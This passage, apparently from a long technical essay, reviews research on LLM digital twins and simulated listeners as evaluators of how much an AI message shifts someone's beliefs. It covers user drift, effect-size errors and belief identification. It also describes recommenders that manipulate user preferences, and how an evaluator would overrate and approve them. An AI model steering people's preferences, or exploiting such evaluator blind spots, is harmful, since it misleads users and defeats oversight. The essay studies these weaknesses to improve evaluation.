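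The twins predicted opinions less accurately than facts. The combined twins answered 81% of questions about facts and behavior correctly, compared with 85% for the retest. For political attitudes and votes, the figures were 71% and 78%. An evaluator of persuasive messages will mostly work with questions about opinions.

Rich data gave no gain at all on five economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to keep, share or entrust to others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average and the demographic twins by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people missed their own earlier choices by 0.21. (Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. The data collection and first analyses came before the company.)

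### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mostly at Columbia University, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from a public dataset of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or how they felt about hiring algorithms, and put the same questions to each person's digital twin.

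The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins ranked people perfectly and 0 would mean they ranked them no better than chance. For the demographic twins it was 0.145, so the extra data helped somewhat in telling people apart.

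Predictions can rank people more accurately without getting closer to their actual answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might put both at 3. Twins built from richer data might put them at 3 and 5, which gets the order right but is still one point off for each person. The order may be enough for a market researcher looking for the likeliest buyers, but an evaluator measuring the homeowner's belief shift needs accurate values.

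### Why the two studies sound so different

The two accuracy figures, 72.8% and 0.748, measure different things. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the General Social Survey. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629 by this method.

The headline correlations differ even more. Park and colleagues report 0.86 for personality with their combined twins, but they calculated it within each person, across five traits. Suppose most people rate insulation above heat pumps and heat pumps above solar panels. A twin that always gives the ratings 6, 4 and 3 will correlate strongly with almost anyone's ratings, even though it gives the same ratings for the homeowner and her neighbor. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for one outcome at a time,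 which removes this advantage.

In the supplement to the study by Park and colleagues, the interview twins' correlation for personality is 0.83 within people and 0.56 across them. For the economic games, it is 0.48 within people and 0.11 across them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with other models. Their twins had average accuracies of 68% to 72% on 17 tasks, but most correlations across people on single questions were below 0.30.

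A correlation of 0.56 is still far above 0.20, so the method of calculation can't explain the whole difference. The questions probably matter too. The General Social Survey covers religion, work, family and politics, which people also talk about in a two-hour interview about their lives. Many of the Columbia questions concerned things the participants had never seen before. In *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey reached an across-person correlation of 0.59 with the best setup. The researchers withheld the 183 test questions from the twins, but these questions came from the same survey as the data used to build them.

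Simulators predict responses to new material less accurately, even when they are built from interviews. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed 51 office workers about how they handle documents and then had them rate four ideas for AI tools. The workers' simulated twins, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, matched 30% of the ratings exactly. A model with no information about the person matched 26%, and the workers themselves matched 45% of their own ratings three days later. About 30% of the workers flatly rejected one of the ideas, an audio assistant, but only one twin gave it a comparably negative response. A message that an AI system has just composed for one listener is also new material, so these results and Columbia's are closer to the evaluator's task than the survey results are.

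The model may explain part of the gap. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but no setup had an average correlation above 0.232. Park and colleagues got better results when they ran Columbia's tests for distortion with Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1. But they used their own participants and questions, so the improvement could come from the model, the interviews or the more familiar subject matter.

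### How much the twin adds about one person

Digital twins can predict how a group responds and still contain almost no information about its members. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 experiments from the dataset behind the Columbia twins. In each, people saw one of two versions of a task. The researchers subtracted each version's average from the answers and checked whether the twins could predict who was above or below it. The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the twins came close to the human difference between the two versions, but their correlation with individuals was 0.003.

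Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model. Wang and colleagues also tested newer models on predicting how American partisans think the other party sees them, a task where knowing someone's own party should help. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The newer of two Qwen models did slightly worse than the older. General progress in AI had so far improved results on this task only a little.

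The size of a correlation determines how far a twin can narrow down one person's belief. If beliefs among similar homeowners have a standard deviation σ, and the evaluator makes the best straight-line use of a twin whose correlation with them is ρ, the typical error that remains is

σ√(1 − ρ²)

If σ = 0.20, a correlation of 0.20 leaves a typical error of 0.196, hardly better than guessing the average for everyone. The correlation of 0.59 from the German survey leaves 0.16. In the earlier example, the homeowner's true shift was 0.15 and the rule flagged anything above 0.10, so the evaluator could tolerate an error of 0.05. A typical error that small requires a correlation of about 0.97, and even then roughly a third of estimates would miss by more. If survey correlations are any guide to beliefs about heat pumps, current twins are far too inaccurate for a verdict that close.

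More data helps only if it bears on the question. Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, and the accuracy of the interview twins fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Zhang and Ma predicted personality nearly as well from a subset of closely related answers as from all the data they had. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's old Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire. The posts didn't consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the error. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but an AI system's records of its users probably look more like a collection of posts than a structured interview.

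### Typical people in place of real ones

When a twin's answer is wrong, it tends to be too close to the average. In the Columbia study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that on ordered survey questions, demographic twins' answers had 70% of the spread of human answers, and combined twins' answers had 87%.

A good predictor should produce some of this compression. If the evaluator has little information about someone, a guess near the average minimizes its expected error, and the conventional statistical model had a spread of 85% too. But compression makes predictions less accurate for people with unusual views. If the homeowner would have asked her neighbor and ended at 0.20, a compressed twin might predict 0.45. The evaluator would then compute a shift of 0.35 instead of 0.60, and if it flags shifts above 0.40, it would wrongly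 clear the message.

A related error is stereotyping, in which the twin gives the typical answer of the person's group instead of the person's own. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peng and colleagues found that their full twins' answers were on average 0.132 away from those of twins built on demographics alone and 0.252 away from those of the real people. With rich data, twins can match the person better than the group. The combined twins of Park and colleagues agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the demographic prediction 69% of the time. They still overstated the link between people's attitudes and ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. An evaluator with this fault might overestimate how far a homeowner's party determines her view of heat pumps.

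Twins can also answer factual questions more accurately than the people they simulate would. Zhang and Ma used a classic task that asks people to estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low figure. Three of their models gave the correct answer, 54, in at least 93% of cases, regardless of which person they were simulating. Peng and colleagues likewise found near-perfect knowledge in twins of participants whose own knowledge had gaps. This is a serious fault in a model of belief. If a twin of the homeowner reflects the model's knowledge of heat pumps instead of hers, it will place her belief under silence too close to the truth and understate how much an accurate message taught her.

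### What a superhuman predictor could gain

Some of the missing accuracy is clearly achievable. In the economic games, people's first choices correlated at 0.44 with their choices two weeks later, across people within each game, while the correlation for the interview twins was 0.11. People therefore differ in lasting ways that the twins miss. The fine-tuned model also did better than Opus 5.5 on the survey questions, so Opus 5.5 had not reached the limit of what is predictable.

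However good its inference, a predictor can only use the information it has. Park and colleagues had a language model label the interviews, and it found explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. A superhuman predictor might find clues to the other half that the labeling model missed. Where the interviews hold no clues, it would need other data, such as a record of what the person reads or buys.

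A reliable predictor would also need to indicate when its predictions were likely to be wrong. Running a twin twice doesn't show this, because the combined twins repeated 95% of their own survey answers even though only 73% matched the person's. Asking for probabilities works better. When Opus 5.5 had to state a probability for each possible answer, its figures were well calibrated, so answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. But well-calibrated predictions can still be uninformative, and the demographic twins were well calibrated too.

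It is tempting to treat retest agreement as the most that any predictor could achieve. But retest agreement measures how unstable people's answers are, and a predictor can beat it. Imagine someone who says yes to a question on 90% of occasions and no on the rest, at random. Two of her answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a predictor that always says yes is right 90% of the time. The same holds for any number of options. If she gives option k with probability p_k, independently each time, then

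Σ p_k² ≤ max p_k

The left side is her retest agreement, and the right side is the accuracy of always predicting her most likely answer. The inequality holds because each p_k² is at most p_k times the largest probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.

Similarly, under the standard assumption that random errors on the two occasions are independent, a retest correlation of r allows a predictor to correlate with a single answer at up to √r. For ordered survey questions, Park and colleagues report a retest correlation of 0.76, which puts the limit at about 0.87. Their combined twins reached 0.64, or 0.74 after a correction for the instability of the answers. The corrected figure should be compared with 1 rather than with 0.76, because the correction has already removed the instability that keeps the retest correlation below 1.

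Retest agreement can also be too high to serve as a ceiling on predictive accuracy. If people choose at random the first time and then remember their answers, their two sets of answers match perfectly, though nobody could have predicted the first set. Park and colleagues suspect that some of their own participants remembered their earlier answers. For 108 of 131 questions, the two-week correlation was higher than the reliability other researchers had estimated from interviews two years apart.

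Some of the instability may have identifiable causes. The homeowner might give a different answer on the day her gas bill arrives, or after a survey question about climate change. A twin built from an old interview has no way to distinguish such changes from noise. A predictor with information about the bill and the order of the questions could anticipate some of these changes, and could then predict her answer on a given day better than her own answer from two weeks earlier does.

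## Why predicting answers is not predicting what a message changes

Most of the accuracy figures for digital twins measure how well they predict people's answers in a fixed situation. The evaluator needs the difference between two situations, and a simulator can be good at one task and bad at the other. Suppose half of a group of homeowners receive a message that raises their average belief from 0.50 to 0.60. Simulator A overestimates every homeowner's belief by 0.20, with or without the message. Simulator B is exactly right about homeowners who didn't get the message and overestimates the belief of those who did by 0.10. A's average error is 0.20, but it gets the effect of the message exactly right because the errors cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. B's average error is only 0.05, but it estimates the effect at 0.20, twice the true value.

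Errors that the message itself causes don't cancel. Simulators built from language models are prone to such errors because of their training text.

### How changing the message changes the listener

In ordinary text, people rarely receive messages at random. Detailed advice about heat pumps mostly goes to people who asked for it. When the evaluator tells a language model to play the homeowner and shows it such advice, the model infers whatever the prompt leaves out about her from everything in the prompt, including the advice. If the evaluator swaps the advice for something else, the model may infer different details and so play a different woman. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*.

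Say the prompt gives her age and sex and mentions that she owns her house, but leaves out whether she has solar panels. Half of the homeowners who fit this description have them. Panels make electricity cheaper, so their owners have more confidence in heat pumps to begin with:

| | Belief under silence | Belief after the message | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has solar panels | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
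| Has no solar panels | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |

In a real experiment, a coin toss decides who gets the message, so about half of each group has panels and the comparison recovers the true average shift of 0.30. Write L for what the prompt states about her, X for what it leaves out, A for the message or silence, and Y for her belief. For each condition a, the experiment measures

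Σ E(Y | A = a, X, L) × P(X | L)

where E is an average and the sum runs over the possible values of X. The simulator reads L, then A, and only then settles X. It computes

Σ E(Y | A = a, X, L) × P(X | A = a, L)

The two formulas use the same beliefs but different weights. Suppose that in the model's training text, 70% of the people who got such advice had panels, compared with 30% of those who got none. The simulated belief is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84 after the message and 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.42 under silence. The simulated shift is 0.42, even though the model predicts exactly how each kind of homeowner responds. An evaluator that flags shifts above 0.40 would wrongly flag the message.

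Lin and colleagues show that the extra 0.12 comes from a difference in how many people have panels. A group in which 70% have panels is more confident than a group in which 30% do, by 0.08 if both read the message and by 0.16 if neither does, for an average of 0.12. When the two conditions are equally common, subtracting this average from the simulated effect always gives the true effect. In practice nobody can do this, because it requires knowing X.

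The bias can also make the simulated shift too small. If the reply sounds like an answer to a skeptic, the model may infer that its reader has no panels. With the two percentages reversed, the simulated shift is 0.76 − 0.58 = 0.18, well below the true shift of 0.30. Giving the evaluator the homeowner's actual belief of 0.80 helps, since it then has to simulate only the silence. But with 30% panel owners under silence, it would still estimate 0.42 instead of 0.50 and get a shift of 0.38.

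Inferring facts about the listener from the message is sometimes reasonable. If the speaker mentioned her solar panels, she probably has some. Pearl's recipe starts with this kind of inference, then holds the inferred facts fixed while the message changes. A simulator that starts afresh for each condition infers these facts from different evidence each time, so it compares two different people.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) offers a partial defense of simulators. Human subjects also fill in facts that an experiment leaves out, and what they fill in may depend on the treatment. The defense works for facts about the world. A real homeowner who reads an enthusiastic reply might conclude that the government must be offering a subsidy, and any resulting change in her belief is part of the message's effect. But she can't conclude from the reply that she has had solar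 panels since last summer. Drift is an error when it changes facts about the listener that were settled before the message arrived.

### Checking traits that a message cannot change

This suggests a test. The evaluator can ask the simulated homeowner, after the message and again after silence, whether she already has solar panels. If the shares who say yes differ by more than chance would explain, the simulator has changed the listener along with the message. Lin and colleagues use questions of this kind as "negative controls", a term from epidemiology for outcomes that a treatment cannot affect. They measure drift by the total variation distance between the answers Z in the two conditions:

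½ Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|

The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If the shares of panel owners are 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.40.

In their survey experiment, the researchers gave language models the age and sex of real respondents to American opinion polls, followed by a leading statement arguing that the government should treat illegal immigration as either a high or a low priority. In separate branches of the conversation, they asked for the simulated person's own view on the issue, race, citizenship, party, ideology and views on other issues. In two further experiments, simulated users asked for a book or a movie from a chatbot instructed to be biased for or against a particular title. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and several smaller ones that anyone can download.

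The simulated populations differed between conditions in most of these tests. In the movie experiment, two of the weaker models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that models that infer context better will drift more, which would be a problem for a superhuman predictor. But the evidence is mixed, because Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model in the survey. Some of their controls are also weaker than others. A leading statement about immigration can't change a person's race, but it might change how much a real person worries about terrorism.

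Their remedy is to fix more of the listener in advance. In the homeowner's case it would work like this:

1. *Ask.* Question the simulated homeowner about her solar panels in both conditions.
2. *Draw.* Pick one of her answers at random from the two conditions combined.
3. *Fix.* Write that answer into the prompt for both conditions.
4. *Repeat.* Run the simulation again, measure the drift, and add further facts if it is still too large.

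Across many simulated homeowners, half in each condition would now have panels, and the simulated shift would return to 0.30. In the survey experiment, drift did fall over successive rounds. The results for books and movies were less consistent, and GPT-OSS-20B improved little. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift in several models, while adding facts specific to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it.

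The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then leveled off. No real people read the same statements in these experiments, so we can't tell whether the effects leveled off at the right values. Adding facts can also introduce error. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found that simulated people give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. If the prompt mentions solar panels, for example, a simulated homeowner may give them more weight than the real homeowner does. They recommend telling the model that treatments were assigned at random, and combining this with fine-tuning.

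A digital twin leaves less room for drift than a prompt with an age and a sex, but a long profile does not guarantee accurate estimates of effects. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 complete profiles of about 127,000 characters each from the dataset behind the Columbia twins. These twins took part in two experiments on whether people choose differently when they have to opt out of organ donation or green energy instead of opting in. Their estimates of the effect were substantially biased in both experiments, though drift may not have been the cause.

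### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) has the clearest comparison of the two kinds of accuracy. It uses a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received either no intervention or one of 11, such as reading a statement of the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a tedious task that participants could do to have trees planted. Li and Ji gave three language models each participant's profile and the text of any intervention that person had received, and had the models predict the person's responses. They then compared these predictions with those of two ordinary regressions that used the same personal details.

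| Average error, in points out of 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' error was 1.07 times that of the regressions when predicting individual answers, and 2.10 times when predicting average treatment effects. Anyone who checked only the individual answers would have missed the larger gap. But the regressions had a big advantage in predicting treatment effects, because Li and Ji fitted a separate regression to each condition, using data from people who had received that intervention. The language models had to work out each intervention's effect from the text. So the comparison doesn't show that regressions are better at predicting the effect of a new message.

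Choosing a simulator by how realistic its answers are can make its predictions of treatment effects worse. Li and Ji tested several prompts on 5,093 people who had received no intervention, as a researcher might before the experiment's results come in. The most accurate prompt showed the model how six similar people had answered. Using it on the whole experiment increased the error in predicted treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the tree-planting task, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt made the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behavior. It didn't consistently improve predictions of individual answers, but it reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations.

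The predicted effects weren't reliably more accurate in countries where the predicted answers were more realistic. The correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10, and Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two other climate experiments with 20,785 people in total.

One cause they identified is that the models link attitudes to actions too closely. Belief in climate change correlated with work on the tree-planting task at 0.11 among real participants, but among simulated ones the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt to reason from values. When Li and Ji rewrote interventions to argue the opposite case, the simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the simulated actions followed no clear pattern. An evaluator can avoid this fault by judging messages by their effect on beliefs, but a regulator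 applying the AI Act can't, because the Act concerns decisions.

### Whether stronger models do better

Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and now old. Older models can still do well at a less demanding task. The economist Steve Bickley describes a *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. It often predicted well which of several treatments would have more effect, but its estimates of the effects were about twice their real size. If the factor were always two, an evaluator could correct the estimates by halving them.

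Newer tests suggest that the inflation varies a great deal. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 published experiments with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The three models usually got the direction of an effect right, and the best untuned model in the comparison did so about 83% of the time. The researchers measured effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. The three models' estimates were off by between 1.25 and 3.90 on average, while those of a smaller and less heavily trained model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, were off by 0.80.

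Much of this error probably arises because the simulated people's beliefs vary too little. Suppose a message raises homeowners' average belief by 0.06 and their beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20, so d is 0.3. A simulator that predicts the 0.06 exactly but has a standard deviation of only 0.05 would produce a d of 1.2. Ye and colleagues attribute the lack of variation to the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable. In one of the experiments, each of the three models gave identical answers for everyone in the same condition.

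The evaluator's belief shift isn't divided by the spread, so its error could be much smaller than these figures suggest. But when a simulator's answers vary too little, tiny differences look like real effects, and an evaluator with the same fault would find influence where there was none. Some of the 53 comparisons in the experiments had shown no significant effect in humans. The untuned models correctly identified between two and five of these, and a model that Ye and colleagues had trained for the purpose identified 14.

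### Predicting real changes of mind

Predicting whether a message changes one particular person's mind is harder. Reddit's ChangeMyView forum provides natural test cases, because people post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models played the poster and judged, one reply at a time, whether the reply would change their view.

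Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would get 50% right, while the best model got about 59%.

The models made different kinds of mistakes, even though they agreed with one another more than with the posters. GLM-4.7 mostly failed to recognize replies that had changed the poster's mind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite mostly accepted replies that hadn't. Replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely to persuade real posters but less likely to persuade the models. When the researchers asked the models to judge as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all of them predicted fewer changes of mind. An evaluator's estimate of a listener's resistance could therefore depend on how its designer worded the task.

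The test was hard because the models had only one post from each poster and nobody had assigned the replies at random. A poster may have ignored a good reply because a similar one had already convinced them, or because they never read it. Probably no predictor could have reached perfect agreement with this information. An evaluator with records of long conversations with a listener might do better, but these scores don't justify trusting a current model's judgment of a particular reply.

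Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, ran a related test on newer models using conversations between real people and ChatGPT. She found points where the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had language models write the user's next message. She then compared how often real and simulated users pushed back (disputed the chatbot's answer or insisted on their own position).

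| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

GPT-6 Luna came closer than Claude Opus 5.5 to matching how often real users pushed back overall, but its pushback didn't vary with the chatbot's stance. Opus pushed back far too often, but reacted to the stance at least as strongly as real users did. Opus was tested on about 200 of the conversations, in which real users' pushback differed by 11.8 points between stances. The pushback count missed some of Luna's reaction, because Luna often replied to a challenge by claiming that the chatbot had misunderstood its request. Counting about half of those replies as pushback narrows the gap with real users but doesn't close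 it.

Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back against 21% of challenges that another model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, while real users pushed back against 19% and 24%. Sometimes it argued against the opinion of the user it was playing. Showing it how real users had replied in similar situations didn't help. If simulated beliefs behave like this too, an evaluator would underestimate how far a false message misleads people, because its simulated listener would recognize the falsehood. This error would be especially damaging for detecting manipulation. The evidence is only suggestive, because the chatbot's challenges were not randomly assigned to users and a language model did the labeling.

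### A test where the truth was available

Researchers can check counterfactual estimates for simulated people, because they wrote the rules for how those people change. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2022 for recommender systems. Their simulated users chose items from a list according to their current preferences, which then shifted depending on what the users expected to be shown next. The researchers trained a listener model on records of what users saw and chose. They gave the model the rule linking preferences to choices, but not the preferences themselves or the rules for how they changed.

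They then used the model to judge new recommenders. Some were trained to maximize long-run engagement and did so by steering users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Others were trained to balance engagement against a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences or from the "natural" ones that a random recommender would have produced. One score measured how much users would have liked the recommended items if they had their natural preferences. A high score suggests that a recommender is safe, and a negative score means that users with their natural preferences would on balance have disliked the recommendations.

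| Recommender | True score | Score from the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, trained on the users themselves | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Engagement only, trained on the learned model | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| With penalty, trained on the users themselves | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| With penalty, trained on the learned model | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The learned model correctly ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones. Its only ranking mistake was to swap the two penalized recommenders, whose true scores were nearly equal. That ranking would have been good enough for a developer choosing which system to release. But a regulator relying on the model's scores to enforce a rule against negative scores would have approved all four systems.

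The learned model's errors also differed by type of recommender. It scored the two manipulative recommenders more than 3 points too high, and the penalized ones 0.69 and 0.02 points too low. The large errors probably arose because the manipulative recommenders pushed users into states that were rare in the training records, so the model had little data about them. An evaluator would have the same difficulty with a speaker that finds an unusual way of influencing people.

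This experiment was easier than the homeowner's case in one important way. The recommenders that produced the training records chose items based only on what users had previously seen and chosen, and the model had all of that history too. The items shown therefore gave the model no further information about the user, so there was no cause for drift. But in ordinary text, people choose what to say to one another for reasons that the text often leaves out.

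### What randomized data would repair

Randomized data from real listeners would remove the cause of drift. If a coin toss decides whether a homeowner gets the message, then P(X | A, L) equals P(X | L) in the records, which therefore give a model trained on them no basis for inferring solar panels from the advice. A field trial could also directly measure what homeowners believe on average when they get no answer, so nobody would need to predict what they do in that case.

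Measuring the average shift in belief from a single message isn't expensive. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20, a trial with 800 people in each group can measure it to within about 0.02.

Such data can also correct a flawed simulator without retraining it. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that however closely simulated answers resemble human ones, the resemblance can't guarantee an unbiased estimate of an effect. They favor calibration, in which researchers measure the simulator's error on a sample of real people and subtract it. Suppose a simulator puts the average shift among 10,000 homeowners at 0.42. In a trial with 1,000 of them, the real shift is 0.31, while the simulator predicts 0.43 for the same people. Its error is 0.12, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.30. This works even with a bad simulator,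 as long as the people in the trial are representative and receive the same message, though a bad simulator adds little to what the trial would show alone.

Retraining is more ambitious, because the simulator is supposed to learn how messages work and apply this to new ones. Results so far are mixed. Ye and colleagues trained their model partly on simulated participants whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and effects of 63 experiments. On the 15 experiments left out of training, its estimates of Cohen's d were off by 0.22 on average, and it predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5% of the time.

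*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. The researchers fine-tuned older open models, from the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, on a pilot sample of a fifth of each trial and tested them on people from the rest. Models fine-tuned only on related studies estimated the effect of a cash payment in Sweden at between −5 and 45 percentage points, while the effect among the test participants was 4.7 points. After training on the Swedish pilot data, the models predicted vaccination rates closely and could predict to some extent who would get vaccinated. But the effect of the payment in the pilot happened to be only 1.6 points, and the models' estimates were between 1.6 and 2.8. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models did no better than a forecast of no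 effect.

Batistoni and colleagues also explain why this was hard to detect from the accuracy of individual predictions. They scored those predictions by squared error, and an effect of 5 percentage points changes that score by only about 0.002. A model can therefore miss the effect completely and still score almost as well, so training does little to make it learn the effect.

The difference between the two studies may come from the number of experiments. A model given one small trial can do little more than memorize its noisy result, whereas a model given 63 experiments has some chance to learn which kinds of treatment work. An evaluator of AI systems would also need data on many different messages, because a system that writes a new message for every listener never sends the same one to 800 people. Developers could collect these data by randomly choosing among several acceptable replies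 in ordinary conversations and later asking some of the users what they believe. This would show how the choice among those replies changes beliefs on average. To measure influence relative to silence, developers would also have to leave some users without an answer.

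## Inferring beliefs from what people say and do

Nobody can observe a belief directly, though researchers who ask people what they believe after a trial, or who score a digital twin against survey answers, treat the answers as the beliefs. The evaluator can observe what the homeowner says, what she signs and which bets she takes, and has to infer from these how likely she thinks a heat pump is to cut her bills. Even an evaluator that predicted all of this behavior perfectly could still be wrong about her belief, because people with different beliefs can behave the same way.

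### Different beliefs, identical bets

Economists traditionally infer beliefs from bets. Suppose the homeowner can take a bet that wins her x dollars if a heat pump would cut her bills and loses her y dollars if it wouldn't. She thinks the chance is 50%. But money is worth twice as much to her if heat pumps work, because she could then put it toward buying one. She takes the bet whenever

0.5 × 2x > 0.5 × y

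Her sister thinks the chance is two in three and values money equally either way. She takes the bet whenever 2/3 × x > 1/3 × y. Both conditions simplify to 2x > y, so the sisters accept and refuse exactly the same bets.

Economists call the homeowner's attitude to money state-dependent utility, because the value of a dollar depends on which state of the world turns out to be real. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general result. Suppose a person's choices fit a belief μ and a utility u_s in each state s. They fit any other belief μ̃ equally well, as long as it gives every state some probability and we rescale her utility to

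ũ_s = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s

Her belief is therefore not identified, which means that no amount of data fixes it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Assuming that money is worth the same in every state does fix it, and nearly all methods of measuring beliefs rely on this assumption. Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

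The resulting error can be very large. Tsakas describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she would also be indifferent if she thought the chance was 10% and valued money 81 times as much in the case where he recovers and can enjoy it with her.

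Subtracting one inferred belief from another doesn't remove the error. Suppose the homeowner would believe 0.50 under silence and believes 0.80 after the message, and in both cases money is worth twice as much to her if heat pumps work. Her bets look like those of someone who goes from 0.67 to 0.89, so the evaluator computes a shift of 0.22 instead of 0.30. The evaluator could avoid this error by comparing odds, because the message multiplies both her true odds and her apparent odds by four. But comparing odds doesn't help if the message also changes what money is worth to her. Suppose it leaves her belief at 0.50 but makes her want a heat pump so much that money becomes worth twice as much to her if they work. Her apparent belief then rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the evaluator reports a shift in belief when only her wants have changed.

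Some theorists thought it didn't matter that several beliefs can fit a person's bets, since each predicts her future bets equally well. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that we often want to know people's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their bets. An investor who consults a property expert wants to know what the expert thinks will happen to prices, not whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, the evaluator needs to know the homeowner's belief itself, because its verdict is about that belief.

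### Tsakas's proxy event

Economists have proposed several ways to recover beliefs from richer data. Jacques Drèze studied choices in which people can influence the outcome themselves. Edi Karni and others used hypothetical choices in which the researcher stipulates the probabilities, while Jay Lu used how people's choices vary with the information they receive. Tsakas objects that such data are mostly complex and cumbersome to collect, though this would hinder a superhuman predictor less. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) separates utility from belief by having people also rank outcomes across different states of the world, such as a policy in one city against a policy in another.

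Tsakas's own method adds another uncertain event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the paralyzed man is eligible for a trial of a new drug, and his wife learns that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Researchers then ask her, with payment for accuracy, how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralyzed. Each question takes his health as given, so it no longer matters that she values money more when he is healthy. The method has four conditions:

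1. *No separate stake.* Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care whether he got the drug.
2. *An uninformative case.* If she learned that he got the placebo, she would believe what she would have believed without the trial.
3. *A known probability.* She accepts that his chance of getting the drug is 50%.
4. *A connection.* She thinks the drug affects recovery, so her two answers differ.

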